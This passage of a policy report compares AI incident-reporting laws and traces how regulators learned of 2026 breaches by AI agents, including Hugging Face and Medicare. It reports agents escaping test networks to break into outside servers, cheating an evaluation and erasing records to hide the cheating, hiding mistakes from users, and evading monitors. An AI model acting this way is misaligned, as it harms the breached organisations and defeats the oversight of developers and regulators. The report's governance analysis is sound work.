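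The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) lists the same four categories as California's law. An earlier version of the RAISE Act was broader. It covered stolen weights, a critical failure of safety controls, and a model acting without a user's request, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The event had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but the harm did not have to occur. New York's legislators made the two laws easier to follow together by adopting California's definition, but they also removed most of the early warnings.

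New York's deadline is much shorter than California's. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to notify a new office within the Department of Financial Services. As in California, they have 24 hours if the danger is imminent. The office may share both incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks with other government bodies, whereas California's statute gives officials no clear route for passing on such summaries.

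The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also authorises the office to consider further reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. The office could use this power to require follow-up reports without new legislation. Large developers that fail to report face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The start date was still 1 January 2027 when Public.Law last verified its copy of the law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026), on 24 October.

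Illinois followed in July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the same start date as New York's. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, as the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) confirms. The Attorney General, who can sue, therefore learns of an incident at the same time as the emergency management agency.

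The same four categories appear in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the earlier, engrossed version of SB 315. The enacted text, *Public Act 104-0538*, also requires death or bodily injury before a theft of weights counts as an incident. According to Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments, the penalties are at the same level as New York's.

The states may learn from the reports they receive, though slowly. California must publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027, and New York from January 2028. California's Department of Technology must also review the definitions of frontier models and developers each year, but it need not review the definition of a critical safety incident.

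### China and the US federal government

China splits incident reporting between content rules and cybersecurity rules. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop producing it, correct the model and report to the authorities. They set no fixed deadline. Separate rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give operators of critical infrastructure one hour and most other network operators four hours to report incidents above a severity threshold. Chinese officials may therefore learn quickly of an AI failure that is also a serious cybersecurity incident. Neither set of rules has an equivalent of the American category for a model that deceives its developer.

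The United States has no general federal requirement that frontier developers report AI safety incidents. California and New York have both prepared for one by letting the responsible state office designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with reporting standards at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then meet its state duty by following the designated federal standard.

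This arrangement could leave Cal OES with less information than it has now. Under SB 53, the federal standard does not need to require reports to California, so a company that switched to it might stop sending them. New York avoids this problem by requiring the company to send the state's office a copy at the same time as it reports to federal authorities. SB 53 also does not apply wherever federal law pre-empts it, so Congress could remove California's reporting duty without replacing it.

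Members of Congress have proposed related bills. The AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, introduced in 2024, would have directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to add AI weaknesses to its database of software vulnerabilities and work on voluntary incident reporting. It expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of advanced systems to join a federal testing programme before deployment. It focuses on testing rather than rapid incident notices, and it will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

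### How the trigger changes the deadline

The date a report is due depends as much on when the clock starts as on how long the deadline is. Suppose a company's engineers find an incident in the logs on 23 March, and its lawyers conclude on 2 April that the law requires a report.

SB 53 allows 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident", in the wording that Counsel Stack reproduces. If discovery means finding the event, the report is due on 7 April. But the statute does not define discovery, so the company could argue that it discovered a *critical safety incident* only when its lawyers decided that the event was one, which would move the deadline to 17 April.

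New York's 72 hours run from either of two triggers: a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred, or the developer learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one has. In the example, the deadline is 5 April under the first trigger. It is 26 March under the second, if the logs were clear enough on the day the engineers found them. The section has no express rule on which date governs. The earlier one makes more sense, because otherwise a company could postpone its report by postponing the determination, and the second trigger would have no purpose.

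The engrossed Illinois text avoids this dispute by using only the reasonable-belief trigger. The clock depends on the facts the company had, so a slow legal review does not stop it. The company and the state could still disagree about how much evidence is enough, or about whose knowledge counts. For example, a contractor watching alerts overnight may have seen enough to form a reasonable belief several days before the legal department opened the file.

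Under the EU's Code, the clock starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, which can be long after the harm is public. Suppose a regional power network fails irreversibly on 1 June and the developer first learns on 20 June that its agent contributed. Its two-day limit expires on 22 June, three weeks after the failure made the news. The clock also starts if the developer suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model was involved, even without proof of causation.

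"Without undue delay" is the wording most open to dispute. The *Mapping* study argues that if a duty has no stated period, there is no point at which a company breaches it. That seems too strong, since the Commission could reasonably treat an unexplained silence of three months as undue delay. But officials would have to argue this in each case, and no fixed date would force a company to stop investigating and write to the regulator.

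All these clocks depend on what the developer knows, so a company that monitors its models poorly can delay the start. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to describe in their binding safety frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents. A company that promised to review its logs weekly and then stopped could be in breach even if it had discovered no incident.

### One break-in under each law

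In July 2026, two frontier developers and the UK AI Security Institute published accounts of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems during tests. An invented case makes it easier to see which laws would apply to such an event, because all its facts are known.

In the earlier example, an agent breaks into another firm's server on 2 March and copies customer records. Nobody is injured. The developer finds the break-in on 23 March and can see from the logs that its agent was responsible. The example is set in 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws are in force. The developer is large, has signed the EU's Code and already sells the same model in Europe.

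Under Article 55, the developer first has to decide whether a serious incident has occurred. There has been no death and no disruption of critical infrastructure. But if EU data protection law covers the customers, copying the records may have breached it, and that law protects a fundamental right. The developer might also conclude that the other firm has suffered serious harm to its property. If either applies, the break-in is probably also a serious cybersecurity breach, and the Code's five-day limit expires on 28 March.

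The developer could instead classify the event only as a breach of fundamental-rights law, which would give it until 7 April to report. It could also decide that the copied records were too trivial to count, and the AI Office would then receive no incident report. The company would still need to consider whether the event undermined its case for accepting the model's risks. A developer outside the Code would have to report a serious incident without undue delay but would have no fixed deadline.

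Article 73 would not apply, because a coding or research agent is not normally a high-risk system. If the agent were part of a hiring tool, the provider could still cite the postponement until December 2027.

California's SB 53 covers the theft or alteration of a frontier model's weights, but the agent has done neither. The developer has arguably lost control of the agent, but that is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has been hurt. SB 53 also associates unsupervised cyberattacks with catastrophic risk, but one firm's customer records are very unlikely to be worth $1 billion, the law's threshold for damage. The remaining possible ground for reporting is deception.

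If an agent breaks into someone else's server without trying to hide it, SB 53 probably requires no report, because the break-in alone does not necessarily deceive the developer. But if the agent disguises its commands so that the developer's monitors will miss them, it may have used deception to subvert those monitors. SB 53's exception for testing covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and a test of how well an agent writes code or finds security flaws has a different purpose.

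The developer would still have to decide whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. It could argue that stealing a customer list is weak evidence about whether the model could kill 50 people. A regulator could answer that an agent able to hide a small cyberattack from its developer could hide a larger one. The regulator's argument seems better for a highly capable model, but the developer decides first, and the state may never learn that the developer faced this decision.

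The definition would give the same result in New York and Illinois. If the deception qualified and the logs supported a reasonable belief on 23 March, both reports would be due on 26 March, two days before the EU deadline. California's would be due on 7 April, or ten days later on the company's preferred reading. If the agent hid nothing, the developer would probably not report to any of the three states, but it might report to the AI Office within five days. The 24-hour rule would not apply in any state because the break-in put nobody's life in imminent danger.

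A comparable event in China would probably fall under the cybersecurity rules. The firm whose server the agent entered would have the clearest duty to report it, but only if the incident was severe enough. Officials could then learn about the intrusion within hours without learning that an AI agent had carried it out.

### Reporting duties in other jurisdictions

Elsewhere, model developers have almost no binding duties to report incidents. The *Mapping* study examined the EU and 19 countries that host no frontier developer, so it excluded the United States and China. Of its 105 records on incident reporting, 27 are provisions that impose or recommend some reporting duty, and 78 are confirmed absences of any such provision. Eight jurisdictions, including Canada, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, have no reporting duty, while France and Germany have only the EU's.

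The researchers checked each provision for a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Only six of the 27 set a definite deadline. Two Indian cybersecurity guidelines allow six hours, and a Brazilian resolution on the use of generative AI in the courts allows 72 hours. The other three are EU provisions. Nineteen provisions state no consequence, and three have both a deadline and a consequence: Article 73, its 2026 counterpart for reports to the AI Office, and the Brazilian resolution.

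By this measure, Article 55 is incomplete because it sets no deadline, and the Code is a separate document. The count therefore understates the duties of a Code signatory, which has fixed deadlines under the Code and faces fines under Article 55. This does not affect the broader finding. Nine of the 27 provisions apply to companies that build or provide AI, and only three of those, all EU law, are both binding and in force. No company in the other jurisdictions has a binding duty, as a provider of AI, to report a serious AI incident.

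Several countries rely on older reporting systems. South Korea has a binding AI law for developers above a compute threshold, but neither the law nor its enforcement decree creates an incident-reporting channel. Under guidelines for the financial sector, companies should instead tell their supervisor immediately about an AI incident that could threaten the wider financial system. As of August 2026, officials were consulting on a new notice for developers.

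The Korean guidelines are broader than the EU's Code in that they cover incidents that "may occur", so a bank could report a near miss without first deciding that it undermined a safety case. However, they are voluntary, apply to only one sector, and set no deadline in days and no penalty.

Older reporting systems usually keep their original triggers, so an AI failure that exposes no personal data, interrupts no service and produces no suspicious transaction may not have to be reported to anyone, however dangerous it was. One way around this is to adapt an existing channel, as Israel's anti-money-laundering authority did when it told financial firms to report suspicions that arise from the use of generative AI or deepfakes. Officials can then pick out the AI-related reports.

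Adding penalties may not always produce more reports. India's AI governance guidelines propose a national incident database that would not penalise those who report to it, and an advisory committee on AI in finance recommended a tolerant approach to encourage early disclosure. *Mapping* treats India's lack of penalties as deliberate, unlike the missing penalties elsewhere. The database is not yet operating, so there is no evidence on whether companies would use it.

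Another survey suggests that reporting practice is also weak. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information to assess the readiness of 24 countries as of August 2026. Fewer than 30 per cent of them had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Even if every company met its reporting duties, regulators could miss a pattern across companies. Every duty in the *Mapping* dataset requires an organisation to report on what it controls, and none requires anyone to combine the reports. If agents from three developers each broke into one server using the same technique, each company might judge its own incident too minor to report, and no authority in the study is responsible for connecting the three incidents.

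## How quickly authorities learned of the 2026 agent incidents

In 2026, agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations, and Google's Gemini those of three companies.

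| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to those affected | Notice to an authority | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July (alert), 20 July (link to Hugging Face) | 20 July | Police by 16 July, from Hugging Face; Commission on 20 or 21 July, from OpenAI | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |
| OpenAI: Medicare | 18 June | About 10 August | 10 September | 10 September | By 23 September |
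| Anthropic: three organisations | April onwards | Not established | Not established | Commission, before 30 July announcement | 30 July |
| Google: three companies | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | After a newspaper's inquiry |

Some delays follow from these dates. The Hugging Face figures count from 11 July, the first day of the break-in.

| Delay | Hugging Face | Medicare | Anthropic | Google |
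|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event to developer's discovery | 8 days | About 54 days | Unknown | Unknown |
| Discovery to notice to those affected | 1 day | About 30 days | Unknown | Unknown |
| Event to first authority | 5 days at most | 84 days | 4 months at most | Unknown |
| Event to developer's publication | 10 days | 97 days at most | 3 to 4 months for the earliest tests | Nearly 2 months, if counted from the event |

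### Hugging Face: earlier alerts and a report from the victim

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents reached Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging messages with other agents and that there had been unauthorized internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents probing the research network during ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. On-call staff traced the activity to the test and advised that it could continue.

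A second alert on 5 July led OpenAI to a more serious problem, which was that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service that stores software packages. OpenAI took the service offline that day, blocked the route the agents had used, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The agents found another way onto the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

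If a regulator had heard about the 5 July compromise immediately, it would have had six days to ask whether the tests should resume. But the agents had not yet harmed anyone outside OpenAI, so the company could treat the event as a near miss, which neither SB 53 nor the EU's incident deadlines cover. OpenAI told JFrog, the maker of the software package service, about the flaw on 6 July. Security teams routinely warn suppliers about flaws in their products, but no comparable routine existed for warning an AI regulator.

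The police probably learned of the breach before OpenAI understood its part in it. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The police therefore had a report within five days of the break-in, but Hugging Face could not tell them which company to contact because it did not know whose agent it was.

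On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. (Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reproduces a timeline, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, that puts this contact on 16 July.) OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on 19 July, but nobody at first connected it with Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face passwords and access keys in files the agents had collected, and told Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, and the two companies realised that they were looking at the same attack.

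Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report of roughly ten days between the intrusion and OpenAI's confirmation. That is consistent with OpenAI's dates, but eight of those days passed before the 19 July alert. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection and told the public a day later. A shorter legal deadline counted from discovery could hardly have sped up this notice. Better use of the earlier alerts might have prevented the attack.

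The first notice was also incomplete, as early notices tend to be. OpenAI (2026) described its findings as preliminary in its public account of 21 July, and added on 28 July that the agents had also used four accounts on four other online services during the attack. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the family of research models involved, but it then found another version still in use and shut that down on 29 July. An authority that stopped following the case after the first announcement would have missed the other services and the model still in use.

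OpenAI published its technical report 36 days after the first announcement, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a separate analysis the same day. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but excludes the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, as well as OpenAI's detection and notification work after 13 July. The public record on detection and notification, which matter most for reporting times, therefore relies heavily on OpenAI's own account.

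### Medicare, Anthropic and Gemini

The Medicare notice was much slower. An OpenAI agent entered the statistics portal on 18 June, and OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach, which puts the discovery around 10 August. The company emailed its notice to a general public inbox.

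OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation. The EU's Code of Practice avoids this problem by calling for a short first report. But even if OpenAI had met a deadline of five days from discovery, the government would have waited about 59 days, because most of the delay came before discovery.

The choice of inbox could have added further delay, because staff who sort a public mailbox's complaints, questions and spam may not recognise an urgent security notice. The published dates don't show when a specialist in Canberra first read OpenAI's message. Governments can reduce this risk by publishing a dedicated address for AI incidents, and companies can call as well as write.

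Anthropic announced its three breaches on 30 July. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that the tests dated back to April. If the earliest breach happened that month, the public learned of it 91 to 120 days later. Commission officials said on 31 July that Anthropic had informed them before its announcement. Without a discovery date, we cannot tell whether Anthropic took months to notice the breaches or noticed quickly and waited.

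In Google's case, an outside laboratory was running the test when Gemini entered three companies' systems. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. The laboratory presumably saw the logs first, so Google may not have known until the laboratory told it. In that case, a legal reporting deadline that runs from when the developer becomes aware would not have started until then, unless the law also required the laboratory to report.

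The Commission knew of at least one incident involving Google by 9 October. In a speech that day, Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, referred to incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. She may have learned what happened at Google from the company, another authority or the newspapers.

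### Whether American law required a report on Hugging Face

Only California's SB 53 was in force in July 2026, but New York and Illinois will use the same definition of a critical safety incident from 2027. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies that definition to the Hugging Face breach and concludes that OpenAI arguably did not have to report it.

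They quickly ruled out the three categories that require actual harm, which left deception of the developer. The breach had to meet every element of that category.

**Deceptive techniques against the developer.** The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, which could count as deceiving the company that set it. But Arnold and Llerena pointed out in July that the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task. Public reports at the time did not reveal whether the agents had tried to hide anything.

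OpenAI reported in August that the models sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their work so that the evaluator would not realise they had cheated. The models described these attempts openly in their written reasoning. This evidence makes the deception element much easier to establish than it was in July.

**Subverting controls or monitoring.** The company could still argue that the models' deception targeted a scoring system, whereas the statute concerns the developer's safety controls. A regulator could reply that checking whether a model has cheated is a form of monitoring, and that the same agents also escaped the network controls meant to contain them. The regulator would have to connect the deception to the escape, because the agents may have deceived only the evaluator and broken through the network controls without deception.

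**Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test it designed to measure hacking ability. Arnold and Llerena consider this element arguably met because the test did not aim to elicit deception, let alone an attack on a real company. A lawyer for OpenAI could answer that overreach was foreseeable because the company had told the models to pursue advanced hacking with the usual safeguards switched off. That answer is weak, because foreseeing that something might go wrong is different from designing a test to bring it about.

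**Materially increased catastrophic risk** is the hardest element. Arnold and Llerena argue that the breach, which caused limited financial harm and no injuries, falls far short of the mass casualties or property damage in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Autonomous hacking skill makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability, and if every improvement met the test, developers would have to report constantly.

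OpenAI's statements support the opposing argument. It called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident" in July and later described its agents' capabilities as "a critical shift in the security landscape". SB 53 also includes unsupervised cyberattacks among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe. But OpenAI could point to its finding that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it added the instructions and software that surround its public product. It also says that most of the activity came from a research prototype it never meant to release.

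On balance, the case for reporting is stronger than it was in July, but it still depends on how a court would read "materially". The safeguards in OpenAI's public products are weak evidence about a danger that arose inside the company, where those safeguards were off. SB 53 covers internal incidents, since it requires a report to state whether the incident involved internal use. A cautious company would have reported, though one that didn't would have had a reasonable defence.

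The new evidence of deception also affects the deadline. If OpenAI discovered a reportable incident on 20 July, its 15 days to report ended on 4 August. If it could recognise the incident as reportable only after reviewing the models' written reasoning, it might claim a later start. It had that evidence by 26 August, so the deadline would be no later than 10 September. Arnold and Llerena criticise the law for this kind of circularity, because officials need a report to judge whether a model deceived its developer, but the company need not report until someone has established that it did.

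Any mandatory report would have been short. Arnold and Llerena list questions that such a report could leave open, including how hard it was to escape the test environment, how long detection took and whether similar incidents had happened before. OpenAI voluntarily answered several of these in August. California will anonymise the incident report totals it publishes, so they won't show whether OpenAI also filed a report.

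Arnold and Llerena propose a wider reporting trigger that would cover unexpected events, signs of advanced hacking or biological capabilities, and failures of safety or security. It would probably have covered both the 5 July compromise and the Hugging Face breach. They don't think every such event needs an urgent report, and they say a slower timetable might be enough for the Hugging Face breach. Where rapid reporting would interfere with the response, they suggest a simple notice first and a fuller account later. In the Hugging Face case, even a simple notice on 20 July would have been useful, because OpenAI had not yet found all the services its agents had used.

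The other breaches are no easier to fit into the definition, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met it. For the Medicare breach to qualify, OpenAI would have to find evidence of both deception and increased catastrophic risk. Anthropic was not on the Institute for Law & AI's January list, so it might first ask whether it had trained a model large enough to make it a frontier developer under SB 53.

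### Whether EU law required a report

The EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach only if the Act covered the models and the breach was a serious incident.

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover models in testing, because it exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply if a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

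Without the official's reading, a company could avoid the Act by keeping its most dangerous model off the market, even if the model attacked European firms. But as written, the exemption depends on the purpose and timing of the work, and the official's reading adds a condition about the work's effects. A court might say that legislators should be the ones to add it.

The Commission can argue more easily that the Act covered GPT-5.6 Sol, because that model was also a commercial product, especially if it was on the EU market by 11 July. The lawyers' argument is stronger for the other model in the breach, a research prototype, because it was never on the market. OpenAI says the prototype drove most of the activity.

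Even if the Act applied, the Commission would have to show one of the four listed harms. Nobody died, and there is no public evidence that the attack disrupted critical infrastructure. Fischer and Presta note the argument that the breach caused no serious harm to property and did not infringe fundamental rights. On this view, OpenAI had nothing to report under Article 55.

The Commission could, however, call the attack serious harm to property. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private collections of its code, and a company that has to rebuild systems and replace passwords after such an attack has suffered a loss. If the agents reached Europeans' personal data, the Commission could also rely on EU data protection law. Fischer and Presta report that most of the rogue attacks did not expose personal data, so the property argument is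 probably stronger.

The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance does not bind a court. The Code of Practice supports the Commission's view by setting a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI signed the Code, so it would find it awkward to claim that such breaches never count as serious incidents. But the Code cannot widen the Act, and a court could read the limit as applying only to breaches that also cause one of the harms listed in the Act.

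EU law would be harder to apply to the Medicare breach. As the Commission official reads it, the law covers a model that escapes a test only if the model affects the EU market, and an Australian statistics portal has no obvious connection to that market. A developer that knows of two similar break-ins could therefore have a plausible duty to report only one of them to EU authorities.

### What the Commission received and what it asked for

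The Commission learned of the Hugging Face breach quickly. An official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before their incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July and made this public on 21 July, so it must have told the Commission within about a day of making the link. The Code's five-day limit would have expired on 25 July.

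The official described these contacts as bilateral and said the companies would supply more information. This leaves unclear whether the contacts were formal reports under Article 55 or informal briefings, which a company can give without conceding that the Act applies. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. A voluntary briefing would have given officials the same early warning, but it would not have shown whether OpenAI accepted a duty to report.

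OpenAI also made a filing to the Commission about an incident that outsiders discovered, in which its agents filled a dormant German wiki with posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the incident does not clearly fit any of the Code's categories, since nobody had shown a security breach or measurable harm. The filing suggests that a developer may tell the Commission about a borderline event, at least once the event is public. It is weaker evidence of what a developer does when nobody outside has noticed.

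*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given documents to the AI Office, that the office judged them insufficient, and that it then sent formal requests for information. The Commission has not named the recipients. Virkkunen said only that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world.

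Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, dates the requests to 29 August. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, so it used them within four weeks. If OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, OpenAI received the formal request about 39 days after its first announcement, and Anthropic received it 30 days after its own. The August date makes it unlikely that the AI Office sent the first round on the advice of the scientific panel, which met on 9 October, although Punto Informatico's account suggests that it did.

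News organisations disagree about what to call this step. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the EU is investigating both companies, and Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office opened an investigation. The formal position is more limited. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information from a model developer, and Mondaq describes such a request as a preliminary tool that comes before formal compliance proceedings. None of these accounts reports a decision to open formal proceedings or a finding that either company broke the law.

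"Investigation" is a fair everyday description, since officials are gathering evidence about possible breaches. But a request for information does not by itself mean that the Commission suspects a particular company. At the same time, the AI Office sent requests about copyright and training data to more than 30 other AI companies.

The requests are nevertheless binding. A developer that ignores one, or answers inaccurately or incompletely, risks the same maximum fine as one that breaches Article 55. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model, require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

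Besides the incidents, the questions cover outside evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The Commission can use the answers to check whether a company met its general safety duties under Article 55, without first proving that any one break-in was a serious incident. As with testing in general, though, a company could object that the Act does not apply to the environment in which it ran the tests.

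In the Hugging Face case, the Commission knew the basic fact by 21 July, five weeks before OpenAI published its technical report, but it still had to ask for more information.

### OpenAI's disclosure timetable

On 16 September, OpenAI set its own timetable for publishing cases of misalignment, in which a model's behaviour departs from its intended goals, instructions or safety limits. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced the framework, which OpenAI calls voluntary, along with six reports on earlier behaviour.

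Any OpenAI employee can flag a possible incident. The company's safety and alignment teams then assess what happened, what remains uncertain, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it needs little further work and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. It has set no deadline for larger investigations.

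*OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that, by OpenAI's own account, the Hugging Face breach would have fallen into the group without a deadline, which is for complex cases, especially those that affect third parties. Some delay is reasonable in such cases, because publishing early could expose a victim before it has secured its systems. But these are also the cases an authority most needs to know about, and OpenAI could send a regulator a confidential notice while it postponed publication.

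The new deadlines could still make a large difference in simpler cases. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the discovery dates of several incidents in the September reports. The last column below shows when OpenAI would have published them if the 12-day timetable had started on the day of discovery.

| Discovered | Days until publication on 16 September | 12 business days after discovery |
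|---|---|---|
| 25 May | 114 | 10 June |
| 9 July | 69 | 27 July |
| 9 August | 38 | 25 August |

Regulators might care that, in the incident discovered on 9 July, models had written instructions into their summaries to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour from users. Under the new timetable, OpenAI would have published this on its website seven weeks earlier. The countdown could start after discovery, however, if OpenAI counts from when its reviewers assign a case to a group.

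Discovering an incident can take longer than disclosing it. In one reported incident, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file in an answer. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates such an upload to October 2025, and Financial Express gives 25 May 2026 as the discovery date for what is probably the same event. If so, OpenAI took about seven months to discover the upload and almost four more to disclose it. The new timetable would have removed most of the delay in disclosure, but it would not have led OpenAI to discover the upload sooner.

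OpenAI says it will publish some reports before it has fully fixed the behaviour. This improves on its handling of the Medicare incident, when it finished an investigation before telling the Australian government. But the company's staff decide which incidents to report publicly, and no authority can fine OpenAI under the framework for missing a date. The reports also describe individual cases, and OpenAI cautions that they are not evidence of how often its models misbehave.

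The framework mainly commits OpenAI to reporting incidents to the public. Regulators can read those reports, but the published timetable doesn't give them earlier notice. OpenAI says it is also working on ways to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the September change as a new process for reporting safety issues internally, which is accurate for the part already in operation.

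### Singapore, Australia and California

Governments outside the EU have had to rely more on persuasion. In October, Singapore called for greater transparency about AI incidents, and The Straits Times reported that OpenAI backed the call. Singapore's agreement with Anthropic gives its officials at least one established contact at a frontier developer.

Australia has also pressed for changes after the Medicare breach. OpenAI's apology is valuable because the company admitted it should have shared early findings, but future notices are still at its discretion. A binding Australian rule would need to cover foreign developers and specify where they must send reports, because the Medicare notice came too late and went to the wrong place.

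Criminal law offers little help. Fischer and Presta explain that the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof that someone intentionally entered a computer without permission. When an agent acts on its own, prosecutors may struggle to identify anyone who had that intent. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, although his company had already gone to the police.

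California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times. Because the state is claiming public nuisance and unfair competition, it can argue that OpenAI's conduct was unlawful without proving that any of these events was a critical safety incident.

OpenAI's earlier public statements described a smaller problem. On 28 July, about two weeks before it discovered the Medicare breach, OpenAI said it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face breach, and only a small number of other cases in which its models had used exposed passwords or keys to enter accounts. OpenAI and the state may also be counting different things, since the state could be including events that stayed inside OpenAI's network or caused no measurable harm. The court may have to define "loss of control" before it can decide how often it happened.

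## Scanning public channels for releases and incidents

Authorities learned of most of the 2026 breaches from the developer or the victim, but some evidence of what models do is public. In August 2026, four outside researchers found thousands of messages that OpenAI's agents had left on a German wiki about two months earlier. An authority could run similar searches itself. Most of the work comes after the search, when staff have to discard false alarms, verify the rest and identify whose model was responsible.

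### What public sources can reveal

The timings in this table are typical rather than measured.

| Source | What it can reveal | How soon | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's announcement | Model's name, uses and some test results | At release, sometimes earlier | The developer chooses what to include |
| API model list | Names of models that customers can use | Around the launch | Restricted models may appear only to approved customers |
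| Model repository | Weights, size and licence | At upload | Thousands of modified copies surround the originals |
| App update | Names of new models or features | Sometimes before launch | The feature may never launch |
| Leaderboard | Performance, sometimes under a code name | Sometimes days before launch | Outsiders may have to guess the developer |
| News | What happened and whom it affected | Days after someone notices, or much later | Reporters need a source |
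| Forum | Complaints and odd behaviour | Within hours of someone noticing | Rumours are common |
| Security advisory | A flaw and the products it affects | Often once a fix is ready | It may not mention AI |
| Code repository | Suspicious code and when it appeared | At upload | Harmful code can look ordinary |
| Public server log or edit history | Exact times, actions and text | As events happen | Few sites publish full logs |

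Developers often let customers request a list of available models through an API, the programming interface that customers' software uses to access a model. Leaderboards rank models by performance. In May 2024, OpenAI tested a version of GPT-4o on a public leaderboard under the name "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot" about a week before announcing the model. An official watching that leaderboard would have known that a strong new model existed, but not for certain who had made it.

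Sources like these could be especially useful in California, where officials have to find transparency reports on developers' websites. A program could compare new model names in API lists with the published reports and flag any model without one. Officials would still have to check whether the developer had to publish a report.

A site's logs give the most exact evidence of an incident, but usually only the site's operator has them. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, reported in October that it had investigated its own services and found edits it attributed to OpenAI's agents, as well as millions of automated requests. According to Business Today's *OpenAI agent sparks chaos again; Wikimedia flags millions of requests, unauthorised edits*, most of the edits were tests in areas that ordinary readers don't see. The traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of a Wikimedia data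 service in May, about five months before the foundation's report. An outside scanner could have found the edits but would have needed Wikimedia's logs to connect them with the traffic.

### From raw items to a warning

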